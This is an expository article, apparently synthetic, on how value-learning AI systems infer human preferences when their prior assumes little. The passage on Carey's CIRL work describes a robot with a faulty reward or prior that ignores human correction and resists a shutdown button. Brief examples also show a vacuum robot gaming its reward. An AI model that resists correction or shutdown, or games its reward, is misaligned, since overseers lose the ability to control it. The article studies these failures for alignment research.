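# Learning human values from feedback when the prior says little or nothing

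## What a value learner does and what it means to start without assumptions

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems in which the system learns from evidence what the people it serves want, then acts on what it has learned. Its one fixed aim is to do well by those people's preferences. The usual alternative is to write the objective down in advance, but what designers write down often differs from what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which designers want a clean floor but reward a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

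The *principal* is the person or people whose preferences count. *Feedback* is anything the principal does that gives evidence about those preferences, such as answering a question, picking one of two options, demonstrating a task, or stopping the machine halfway. The learner uses the feedback to update its estimate of the preferences, then chooses an action based on that estimate. The action often prompts more feedback, and the process repeats.

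Many language models are trained with a short version of this loop, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers fine-tune the language model to score well on the reward model. This process retains little uncertainty. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) criticizes RLHF for giving an assistant no incentive to stay unsure about a user's goals, and so no incentive to ask about them. The learners discussed here do keep track of what they don't know, and their builders want them to start with almost no assumptions about the principal.

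### One question, asked with noise

A *reward function* assigns each outcome or action a number representing how much the principal values it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defines reward learning as estimating such a function, most commonly from comparisons between pairs of alternatives. Because people make mistakes, the learner also needs a *feedback model*, the assumed probability of each piece of feedback given each reward function.

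The smallest useful case has two options, A and B, and a principal who prefers one of them. One candidate reward function gives A the value 1 and B the value 0; the other reverses the numbers. The learner asks which option the principal prefers, and each answer is right with probability 0.9, independently of the other answers. If the learner's probability that the principal prefers A is p beforehand, Bayes' rule gives its probability after hearing one answer for A:

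$$P(\text{A preferred} \mid \text{answer A}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

The 0.9 and the 0.1 are the *likelihood*, the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the same answer under different reward functions. From a 50/50 prior, one answer for A raises the probability of the reward function that favors A to 0.9. Each answer for A multiplies the odds by nine, and each answer for B divides them by nine. Three answers for A therefore take even odds to 729 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. Two for A and one for B leave the probability at 0.9, the same as after one answer for A. After three answers for A, the learner should hand over A, because its expected reward is about 0.999, compared with about 0.001 for B.

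The 0.9 in this calculation and the 0.5 that the learner started from did not come from the principal's answers. In the most common feedback model, called Boltzmann-rational, the chance of a correct choice depends on the reward gap between the options multiplied by a rationality parameter. Any pair of values whose product is about 2.2 gives 0.9, so a careful person with a mild preference can give the same pattern of answers as a careless person with a strong one.

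### A set of priors in place of one

A builder who cannot defend 0.5, or any other single number, can give the learner several priors at once. A *credal set* (the term is the philosopher Isaac Levi's) is a set of probability distributions that together represent an agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. Mahtani, in the handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that whatever holds for every distribution in the set holds for the agent, and that where the distributions disagree, some questions about what the agent believes have no answer.

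The *lower probability* of a claim is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. Suppose the builder will say only that the prior probability of A lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Then A has lower probability 0.3 and upper probability 0.6, and B, which is true exactly when A is false, has lower probability 0.4 and upper probability 0.7. The standard update applies Bayes' rule to each member separately. After one answer for A, the member that started at 0.3 rises to about 0.79 and the member that started at 0.6 rises to about 0.93, so the range is narrower than before.

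The *vacuous prior* is the credal set that contains every probability distribution, so it rules nothing out. In the A/B case, it contains every p from 0 to 1, which gives A and B each a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

A *near-ignorance prior* is a large credal set that is vacuous about some questions of interest but not all of them. Suppose the principal chooses between A and B today and again tomorrow, and the builder assumes only that the two preferences match with probability at least 0.8. The credal set contains every distribution that meets this condition. Some of these distributions assign probability 1 to A on both days and others assign probability 1 to B on both days, so the probability of A on each day ranges from 0 to 1. The probability of a match ranges only from 0.8 to 1.

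*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) discusses the best-known example, the imprecise Dirichlet model. Applied to the A/B case, the model treats the principal's preference on each occasion as a draw that comes out A with an unknown chance θ. Its priors let the expected value of θ fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which leaves the next preference completely open. However, they limit the expected value of θ(1−θ), the chance that two successive draws come out A and then B, more than a vacuous prior over θ would. A vacuous prior would let that value go as high as 0.25, while under the imprecise Dirichlet model it cannot exceed 0.125 when the constant that sets each prior's weight relative to the data is 1. The statistician Peter Walley proposed near-ignorance as a substitute for the vacuous prior because a vacuous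 prior leaves the range of probabilities as wide after the evidence as before it.

### Three situations that look alike

"The learner has no idea what the principal wants" could describe a flat prior, a vacuous prior, or a principal who has not made up their mind. A builder needs to respond to each of these differently.

A flat prior is a definite opinion, because the learner at 50/50 is in the same state as one whose builder surveyed a thousand similar people and found that exactly half preferred A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin known to be fair with a coin nobody has examined. A single prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, whereas credal sets can represent the first as the single value 0.5 and the second as the whole range from 0 to 1.

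Flat priors also depend on how the builder describes the possibilities. If the principal's favourite is either A or B, a flat prior gives A a probability of one half. If the builder splits B into red B and blue B, a flat prior gives A only one third, though nobody has learned anything about the principal. The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Suppose the builder knows only that a unit of A is worth between half and twice as much to the principal as a unit of B. A flat prior over the value of A in units of B gives a two-thirds probability that A is worth more, while a flat prior over the value of B in units of A gives a two-thirds probability that B is worth more.

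The red-and-blue example violates what Piatti and colleagues call the *embedding principle*, which requires that the probability of an event not depend on how finely the alternatives are divided. They cite Walley's proof that only the vacuous model satisfies both this principle and symmetry between the outcomes. Defenders of single priors answer that the choice of a list already encodes some of the builder's evidence. That seems fair when the builder drew up the list with the principal in mind, but much less so when the list came from a product catalogue.

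The flat and vacuous priors also lead to different choices. A learner with the flat prior is indifferent between A and B because it expects a reward of 0.5 from handing over either, so a bonus of 0.01 for A is enough to make it hand over A. A learner with the vacuous prior is undecided, and a small bonus doesn't change that. Across the members of the vacuous prior, the expected reward of A with the bonus ranges from 0.01 to 1.01 and that of B from 0 to 1, so some members still favour B by a wide margin.

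Both priors describe a learner who doesn't know what the principal prefers, but some principals have no preference to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues review sixty years of behavioural research on this, beginning with a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people asked the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers on several issues. They arrange responses along a spectrum, from "non-attitudes", where someone with no opinion answers to be cooperative, through preferences constructed on the spot, to genuine and stable ones. In their analysis of RLHF data, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many annotation tasks, such as choosing between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, do measure stable preferences.

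An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives similar evidence. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their pick, and participants did not notice in 91% of those trials. This suggests that they remembered little about many of their choices, but it is limited evidence against settled preferences, because someone can forget which text they picked and still pick it again if asked.

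People can also have firm values that don't rank two options against each other. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a human who has to choose between options they find incomparable will look irrational to the machine, because they may pick at random and choose differently the next time.

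The A/B learner handles these cases badly. Suppose the principal has no preference and answers by coin flip. After three answers the tally is either 2–1 or 3–0, so a learner that began at 50/50 assigns probability 0.9 or 0.999 to a preference the principal does not have. A wider credal set would not help, because the learner would still assume that every answer is right with probability 0.9, and here there is no right answer. The builder could add a third hypothesis under which answers are random. With equal priors on the three hypotheses, three answers for A would then bring the learner's probability for A to about 0.85. But the learner could never determine from answers alone whether such a principal is indifferent, torn or not paying attention.

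### The assistance game

The standard formal setting for value learning is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, the human is a participant as well as a source of data. The human and the machine act in the same environment, and at each step both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The reward function depends on a parameter that only the human observes. Because the reward is shared, the machine gains by learning the parameter and the human gains by teaching it to the machine.

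In their example, a human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1−θ, for some θ between 0 and 1, and can make two items in any combination. The machine watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ. So the machine should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. A human who slightly prefers paperclips might therefore do better to make one of each than two paperclips, giving up a little reward now so that the machine doesn't infer a strong preference and make only paperclips.

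The idea behind the game is more general than its mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states it as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The principles don't specify what form this uncertainty takes. Russell mentions a prior probability distribution only as what the machine has "in a Bayesian formulation".

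Most formulations are Bayesian. An early proposal by Daniel Dewey, quoted in the LessWrong entry *value learning*, gave the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability distribution over them. In the 2016 game, the human's reward parameter is drawn from a distribution that both players know. Laidlaw and colleagues kept this structure when they scaled the game up to house-building in Minecraft, with around 10^400 possible goals. Each goal comes from a predefined collection of houses, so the assistant trains on the kind of goals it will later have to infer. Someone building an assistant for strangers has no such collection of goals to train it on.

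How much the prior matters depends on the rest of the design. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that helps a human build one of two block shapes. The robot assumes that the human places blocks as if working alone, and some placements fit both shapes. If the robot initially assigns a probability below one third to the shape the human wants, no next move by the human can stop it from completing the other one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this problem by changing how the robot interprets the human's moves, without changing the prior.

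The three principles also allow other forms of uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) puts no distribution on preferences. It lets the human's preferences change from round to round, in any sequence fixed before play begins, and measures success by how far the pair's total reward falls short of a benchmark based on the best joint policy in hindsight. A credal set assumes more than this but less than a single prior. In the office-supplies game, it would give the machine a range of average estimates of θ. If that range reaches from below 4/9 to above 5/9, the simple rule for what to make no longer gives an answer.

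The premise of the assistance game leaves most of the design open for a builder who wants to assume little. The builder first chooses a prior, which in the A/B case could be a single number, a range such as 0.3 to 0.6, everything from 0 to 1, or no probabilities at all. Next is the feedback model, including where the 0.9 comes from and how sure anyone can be of it. The builder then decides what happens to each member of the credal set when an answer arrives, and what the learner hands over if some members still favour A and others B. Finally, the builder decides when the learner should hand over nothing yet, and either ask again or leave the choice to the principal.

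## Choosing the prior: one distribution, a wide set, or no constraint at all

A learner with a single prior can always choose an action, because each option has one expected reward and the learner can take the option with the highest, breaking ties arbitrarily. This is the main practical argument for single priors, and working systems use them.

The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues relies heavily on its prior, the collection of houses that supplies its goals. With a simulated human and houses that were not in its training data, the assistant built about 27% of the goal itself and cut the human's actions from about 200 to 158. Real participants rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It can infer a lot from a few moves because houses have regular structures. In one game, it built the walls too tall, and after the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke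 the rest.

A flat prior over everything that fits in the grid would have made that inference impossible. If each cell were equally likely to hold any of the ten block types, whatever its neighbours held, one broken block would tell the assistant nothing about the next. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes the same problem for coin tosses and credits the point to Rudolf Carnap. A prior that makes every sequence of heads and tails equally likely also makes the tosses independent, so after a hundred heads the next toss is still 50/50. A designer who wants the learner to generalise from one choice to another therefore has to weight some patterns of preference more than others. Laidlaw and colleagues took their patterns from data, but their test houses came from the same source as their training houses, so the results don't show how the assistant would do with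 someone who wants to build a maze.

### A prior that leaves out the truth

The maze builder is in the worst position if the prior gives mazes a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. By contrast, a learner in the A/B case that starts with a probability of one in a million for A reaches about 0.83 after seven answers for A in a row.

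In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) calculates how much harm a mistake of this kind can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and the human tells the robot what to do. But in one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where θ is 1 and the sign is wrong, the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average with any strategy.

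A shutdown button doesn't solve the problem, because the faulty robot expects more from continuing than from stopping. Carey raises the average back to 0.9 by hard-wiring the robot to obey the button, but this fails if the robot can avoid the point where the button works. These examples use a faulty reward formula, and Carey notes that trivial changes to them would produce the same problems with a faulty prior. A robot with the right formula but a prior that gives θ = 1 zero probability would expect 2 from the risky action and would also ignore the human.

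As a precaution, a builder can give at least a little probability to every possibility they have listed, but not to those they have left out. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. The robot repeatedly watches the human take the better action, predicts every choice perfectly, and then takes the worse one itself. Similarly, a learner whose list of drinks has a single entry for coffee would count every request for decaf as a request for coffee, and bring regular.

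A credal set does not protect against this, because every distribution over coffee, tea and juice leaves out decaf. Even the vacuous prior includes only distributions over the builder's list. Carey argues that a learner would reliably accept correction only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable.

A learner can also stay unsure when its prior is fine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if a human's move is optimal for two goals, the robot's belief in the right one can stay below 1 after seeing it, however carefully the human acts. If the move is the only good one for the right goal but one of two equally good ones for the wrong goal, a robot that began at 50/50 ends up two-thirds sure of the right goal. The remaining doubt comes from the feedback, and a different prior would only change how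 unsure the robot is.

### Flat over what?

The probability a flat prior gives each possibility depends on how the builder draws up the list, as splitting B into red and blue showed. This makes a flat prior over a long list less safe than it looks for a builder who has no data about the principal and wants to leave nothing out.

Suppose the principal's favourite drink is coffee, tea or juice. A flat prior over the three drinks gives each a probability of 1/3. A builder might instead start with hot and cold, give each 1/2, and divide the hot half evenly between coffee and tea. Coffee and tea then get 1/4 each, and juice gets 1/2. Before any feedback, a learner with the flat prior has no reason to prefer any drink, while a learner with the hot-and-cold prior brings juice.

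Feedback soon shrinks the difference. If the learner asks whether the favourite is coffee, and the answer is right with probability 0.9, one "yes" raises the two learners' probabilities for coffee to 0.82 and 0.75. Three "yes" answers raise both above 0.995. So the choice of list matters most when the learner has to act before it can ask many questions, or when the list is so long that a realistic number of answers can't distinguish between the entries.

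*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes two problems with using a flat prior over reward functions in reward learning. The first is that a flat prior isn't a probability distribution. A reward can be any real number, so a constant density has an infinite total, and no rescaling will make it add up to 1. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. The usual fix is to limit every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which makes the space of reward functions a cube, and to spread the prior evenly over it.

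The cube also introduces a bias. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments the flat prior over the cube makes some *policies* (rules that give an action for every situation) more likely than others to be optimal.

For example, suppose a robot in a simplified kitchen can go to the cold counter, which has only juice, or to the hot counter, where it picks coffee or tea. The value of each drink is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, so each drink is the best of the three with probability 1/3. Going to the hot counter and picking coffee is therefore the optimal policy with probability 1/3, and the same is true for tea. But a policy must also cover situations that the robot never reaches, so two different policies go to the cold counter, one that would have picked coffee at the hot counter and one that would have picked tea. These two split the remaining 1/3, so each is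 optimal with probability only 1/6.

Lazzati and Metelli think an uninformative prior should make every such policy equally likely, and they construct one that does. Their prior limits how good or bad the resulting situations and actions can be, whereas the cube limits the rewards themselves. Weighting the kitchen's four policies equally would give coffee 1/4, tea 1/4 and juice 1/2, the same as in the hot-and-cold split.

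The correction is specific to one environment. If someone moves the tea to the cold counter, equal weight on policies gives coffee 1/2, although the principal's tastes haven't changed. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that their prior changes with the environment and the feedback model, and they show that its balance may not carry over to a new environment. They use it to average over the reward functions that fit the demonstrations, without assuming that anyone's real reward function was drawn from it.

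Another objection, from the philosopher John Norton, is that flat priors can't distinguish ignorance from disbelief. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, illustrates this with a die. A flat prior gives an even number a probability of 1/2, which looks neutral. But if we sort the six faces into three pairs, each pair has a probability of 1/3, with 2/3 against it. For a learner with a thousand candidate goals, a flat prior gives each goal a probability of 0.1%, and so treats any given goal as almost certainly wrong. This does little harm if the learner only compares goals with one another, but a learner that ignores every goal with a probability below 1% would ignore all thousand.

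### Two principles and the one prior that meets both

Walley argues for going beyond single priors from two principles, symmetry and embedding. Under the symmetry principle, a learner that knows nothing about which drink the principal likes best should have the same beliefs if we swap the drinks' labels. Under the embedding principle, splitting tea into green and black, or merging tea and juice into "something else", should not change the probability that the principal likes coffee best.

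Only the vacuous prior satisfies both the embedding and symmetry principles, as Walley proved for finite lists. Suppose coffee had a lower probability of 0.1. By the embedding principle, it would still have 0.1 on a list of eleven drinks, and by the symmetry principle, so would each of the other ten. The probabilities in every distribution in the credal set would then add up to at least 1.1, which is impossible. A longer list rules out any smaller positive number in the same way, so coffee's lower probability must be 0. If all the other drinks are merged into "not coffee", that option also has a lower probability of 0 by symmetry, so coffee has an upper probability of 1.

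*Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (De Cooman and Miranda, 2008) shows that the two principles together are equivalent to the rule that a completely ignorant learner has no reason to prefer one option to another unless the preferred option is at least as good in every case. If biscuits are always welcome, the learner can prefer coffee with a biscuit to coffee alone, but it can't prefer coffee to tea or tea to coffee.

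Their main argument makes the difference between a flat and a vacuous prior precise. If the builder has evidence that the principal's tastes are evenly balanced, every member of the credal set should be balanced too. They call this *strong invariance*. If the builder has no evidence either way, members can lean in different directions, as long as each one that leans towards coffee has a counterpart that leans equally towards tea. This is *weak invariance*. A single prior is a credal set with one member, so it can't satisfy weak invariance without satisfying strong invariance too.

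De Cooman and Miranda add a qualification that matters to builders who treat a credal set as a range of guesses at one correct prior. If there is one correct prior and the evidence is symmetrical, that prior must be symmetrical, and so must every candidate for it. With three drinks, only the flat prior meets this requirement. The argument for a wide set therefore works only if the set as a whole represents what the learner believes and no single prior in it is assumed to be correct.

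Bradley's impossibility result is that no coherent single prior stays the same under every transformation of the possibilities. A flat prior over three drinks stays the same when their names are swapped, but some transformations merge possibilities. A prior that stayed the same both when all the drinks merge into coffee and when they all merge into tea would have to give each of those two drinks a probability of 1, which no coherent prior can do.

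Bradley doesn't think a learner should have to meet this demand, because only the vacuous prior meets it, and a learner with that prior doesn't learn. A milder demand is that swapping or pooling the categories of repeated observations should change nothing. No single distribution meets this milder demand either, but some near-ignorance priors do, and a learner with one of those can still learn when the observations are free of error.

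The two principles are most convincing when the builder's list is arbitrary, but a builder usually knows at least that the principal is human and that more people like coffee than vinegar. Bradley also says that we are almost never completely ignorant. Piatti and colleagues accept the principles as an account of ignorance but doubt that anyone can satisfy both in real applications. They suggest that research should turn to priors that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance, even if that means giving up on satisfying both principles.

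### As definite as the evidence

A builder may know something about human values but not enough to justify a single probability. For this reason, the philosopher James Joyce argued in papers from 2005 and 2010 for using sets of probabilities. He held that beliefs should be as definite as the evidence, but no more so.

His example is a coin of unknown bias, and it applies directly to a principal who chooses repeatedly between A and B. Suppose the builder has no idea how often the principal picks A, and puts a flat prior on θ, the chance of picking A each time. Then every count of A's in 100 choices, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. The probability that the principal picks A fewer than 17 times is therefore 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a six. The builder had no evidence for such a precise forecast, which came entirely from the flat prior on θ.

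A set of priors lets the builder assume no more than the evidence supports. If surveys of similar people suggest that between 30% and 60% prefer A, the range from 0.3 to 0.6 represents what the builder knows, and choosing the single value 0.45 would add precision the surveys don't support.

One objection is that the ends of the range are arbitrary too, since there may be no reason to choose 0.3 over 0.29. The usual reply is that placing an end slightly wrong assumes less than picking a single number from the middle. That seems right in many cases, but a small shift can still change what the learner does. In the office-supplies game, making 50 of each item is best for any average estimate of θ from 0.45 to 0.55, but a range that runs to 0.56 includes values above the 5/9 threshold, where that choice is no longer best.

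Another objection is that Joyce's argument sets no limit on how wide the set should be. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argue that anyone who uses sets to avoid arbitrary beliefs should include every distribution that fits the evidence and the principles of rationality. For an assistant that serves strangers, that could mean nearly every distribution. Aron Vallinder objects that beliefs this imprecise may never respond to evidence.

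### The case for staying with one distribution

Defenders of single priors, who treat the builder's list as evidence, give the same answer for continuous quantities. Bradley discusses this answer using the example of a factory that makes cubic boxes up to two metres wide. A flat prior over width gives a probability of 1/2 that the next box is at most a metre wide, while a flat prior over the area of a face gives 1/4. Jon Williamson and others would use a flat prior over whichever quantity the problem is stated in, and derive the prior over the other quantity from it.

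If two designers build robots for the same person but start from different priors, the robots will produce different estimates of that person's values for reasons unrelated to the person.

A more flexible defence is a *hierarchical prior*, a probability distribution over priors. It lets the learner be unsure which prior is right while still having one overall probability for everything. This answers part of the complaint that a single prior can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin nobody has examined, because the learner's ignorance affects how readily it changes its probabilities. After ten heads in a row, its probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 for the coin known to be fair, but has risen from 1/2 to 11/12 for the unexamined coin, assuming a flat prior over that coin's bias.

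The extra layer helps only when the learner can apply what it learns from one choice to another. It makes no difference for a single fixed preference. A learner that gives equal weight to a prior of 0.2 for A and a prior of 0.8 for A responds to every answer exactly as if it had started at 0.5, and a bonus of 0.01 for A is still enough to make it hand over A before asking anything. The builder also has to choose the top layer, which raises the same questions again. For example, the result of 17/101 came from a flat prior over the unexamined coin's bias.

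## Modelling how preferences produce feedback

Whatever prior the builder chooses, feedback can change it only through the feedback model. Suppose an assistant offers a guest tea and the guest says "no, thank you". If guests who want tea refuse 10% of the time and guests who don't want it refuse 90% of the time, the refusal divides the odds that the guest wants tea by nine. But in a place where everyone politely declines the first offer, both groups refuse equally often, so the refusal isn't evidence either way. The guest's words are the same in both places, so the assistant can't tell from them which model to use.

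### Three models of a choice between two options

Let g be the reward gap R(A) − R(B), which is how much more the principal values A than B. The simplest model is *error-free choice*, in which the principal always picks the option with the higher reward:

$$P(\text{A chosen} \mid R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } g < 0 \end{cases}$$

A learner with this model keeps only the reward functions that rank A above B. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the learner can recover only a ranking, because changing a reward function without changing the order of the options leaves every choice the same. The model also assumes that the principal never makes a mistake. If a principal gets each comparison right with probability 0.9, the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is about 12%, and a single mistake makes the learner permanently discard the true reward function.

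The *logistic* model allows mistakes and makes them rarer as the gap grows. It is the two-option case of the Boltzmann-rational model, and is also known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

$$P(\text{A chosen} \mid R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta g}}$$

Here β is the rationality parameter. The odds of choosing A are e^{βg} to 1, so the 0.9 accuracy in the A/B case corresponds to βg = ln 9, or about 2.2. The principal chooses A 50% of the time when βg is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 99.3% when it is 5.

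Under this model, how often the principal makes mistakes is evidence about the strength of a preference. If the principal picks A over B 90% of the time and A over C 99% of the time, with the same β, the gap in value between A and C is ln 99 / ln 9, or about 2.1, times the gap between A and B. This ratio depends on the exact shape of the curve. It is 1.8 under the *probit* model, in which the principal's estimate of each option's value is off by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Benavoli and colleagues, who use the probit model, regard it as very similar to the logistic model in practice, which is fair when the aim is to predict choices but less so when the aim is to measure the strength of preferences.

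In the *threshold* model, the principal can also answer "cannot tell", and does so whenever the gap is no larger than some limit σ:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{A} & \text{if } g > \sigma \\ \text{B} & \text{if } g < -\sigma \\ \text{cannot tell} & \text{if } |g| \le \sigma \end{cases}$$

A principal who answers "cannot tell" may still value one option more than the other. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the principal values A at 0.30, B at 0.15 and C at 0. They can't tell A from B or B from C, but they pick A over C. From these three answers the learner can infer that the gap between A and C is more than 0.2 and at most 0.4, so it learns something about the strength of the preference even though the principal makes no mistakes.

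Benavoli and colleagues observe that if a questionnaire leaves out the third answer, the same principal has to guess whenever the options are close, and sometimes guesses wrong. Some of the noise in preference data may therefore come from the questionnaire's design.

| Feedback model | Possible answers | Is the likelihood positive for every reward function? | What the choices can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
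| Error-free | A, B | No | The ranking |
| Logistic or probit | A, B | Yes, if rewards and β (or the noise) are finite and the noise is not zero | The ranking and the relative sizes of gaps |
| Threshold | A, B, cannot tell | No | The ranking and limits on gaps, in units of σ |

The third column matters most for a learner with a very wide prior. The learner can rule out a reward function whose likelihood is zero, but if every reward function has a positive likelihood, the standard update cannot narrow a vacuous prior at all. A builder can cause this without noticing by adding a 1% chance of a random answer to the error-free or threshold model, which makes every likelihood positive.

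### Behaviour that fits any values

All of these models assume that the principal's choices tend towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could find out without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. They assume that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The learner has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce this behaviour.

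Every reward function can fit a person's observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Suppose someone always picks A. They may want A and be good at getting it, they may want B and reliably pick the wrong option, or they may pick A out of habit, in which case they could want anything.

This ambiguity can do harm, and it remains however many environments the learner sees. Some other ambiguities in learning rewards from behaviour are harmless, such as not knowing the scale of the rewards, and others go away if the learner watches an expert in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann show the possible harm with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that, whatever the machine does, some reward function it can't rule out makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

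Preferring simple explanations can lead a learner to conclude that a person never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running any fitting planner on its reward function yields the person's behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into a fitting pair. One such pair has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair is close to the simplest possible, and under it everything the person does is the best available action.

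Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and replace the planner with one that reverses the signs back, the behaviour stays the same and the program's length barely changes.

Even a slight difference in length could matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so a difference of ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one. But the proof doesn't establish which of the two pairs is shorter, and the answer may depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the true pair would be the shortest of all in some contrived languages, and they restrict their results to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

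Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair of planner and reward function is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner that reproduced this bias would need to specify its size, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for every other bias. This is a good reason to expect an accurate description of a person to be long. A short description that is roughly right would not reproduce the behaviour exactly, so it isn't a candidate in their argument.

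Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that cannot be learned from any observation. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants or when someone is being irrational.

The A/B case illustrates how strong the assumption has to be. Suppose the learner starts at 50/50 between A and B but doesn't know how accurate the principal is. If nine answers in ten are for A, a principal who prefers A and is right 90% of the time fits the data exactly as well as one who prefers B and is right 10% of the time. If the builder assumes an accuracy of at least 0.6, ten answers for A in a row raise the lower probability of A to 0.98. If the builder assumes only that the accuracy is at least 0.5, the lower probability stays at 0.5 however many answers the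 principal gives, because under one member of the credal set every answer is a coin flip. The builder therefore has to assume some margin above chance, but doesn't have to know the exact accuracy.

### Missing and vague answers

A builder who knows how accurate the answers are may still not know why some are missing. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, give the example of a medical test that is never wrong, for a disease that 1% of patients have. When a patient's result is missing, the probability of no disease stays at 99% only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. If only positive results go missing, the patient certainly has the disease, and if only negative results do, the patient is certainly healthy. A doctor who knows nothing about how results go missing can therefore put the probability of no disease anywhere from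 0 to 1.

The same problem arises with vague answers. If someone says their favourite is "a hot drink", the ordinary update rules out juice and leaves the relative probabilities of coffee and tea unchanged. This assumes that coffee drinkers and tea drinkers are equally likely to give the vague answer. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, and de Cooman and Zaffalon cite work by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern arguing that it rarely holds. The condition is doubtful for preference data too, since an annotator might skip a comparison because both responses are bad.

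De Cooman and Zaffalon's cautious update considers every process that could have hidden or blurred the answer, and keeps the whole range of resulting probabilities. For a single prior P, a claim E and an observation o, the lower probability after the update is:

$$\underline{P}(E \mid o) = \frac{P(E \text{ and } o \text{ certain})}{P(E \text{ and } o \text{ certain}) + P(\text{not } E \text{ and } o \text{ possible})}$$

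"o certain" covers the cases that had to produce the observation, and "o possible" covers all the cases that could have produced it. The lower probability therefore counts cases where the claim is true only if they had to produce the observation, but counts cases where the claim is false if they could have produced it.

For example, suppose an assistant starts a task with a probability of 0.5 that the principal will be pleased, then finishes and hears nothing. If pleased people always stay silent, while displeased people may or may not complain, the lower probability that this principal is pleased is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5, and the upper probability is 1. Silence can therefore raise the assistant's initial probability but can't lower it. If the assistant's designers add a thank-you button that pleased people may or may not press, neither group is certain to stay silent. The range after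 silence is then 0 to 1, so the assistant knows less than it did before.

The Monty Hall puzzle, which de Cooman and Zaffalon also work through, has the same structure as the case without the button. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 3, the host had to open door 2, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3. Switching to door 3 therefore wins with a probability between 1/2 and 1. The well-known answer of 2/3 assumes that the host chooses at random when he has a choice.

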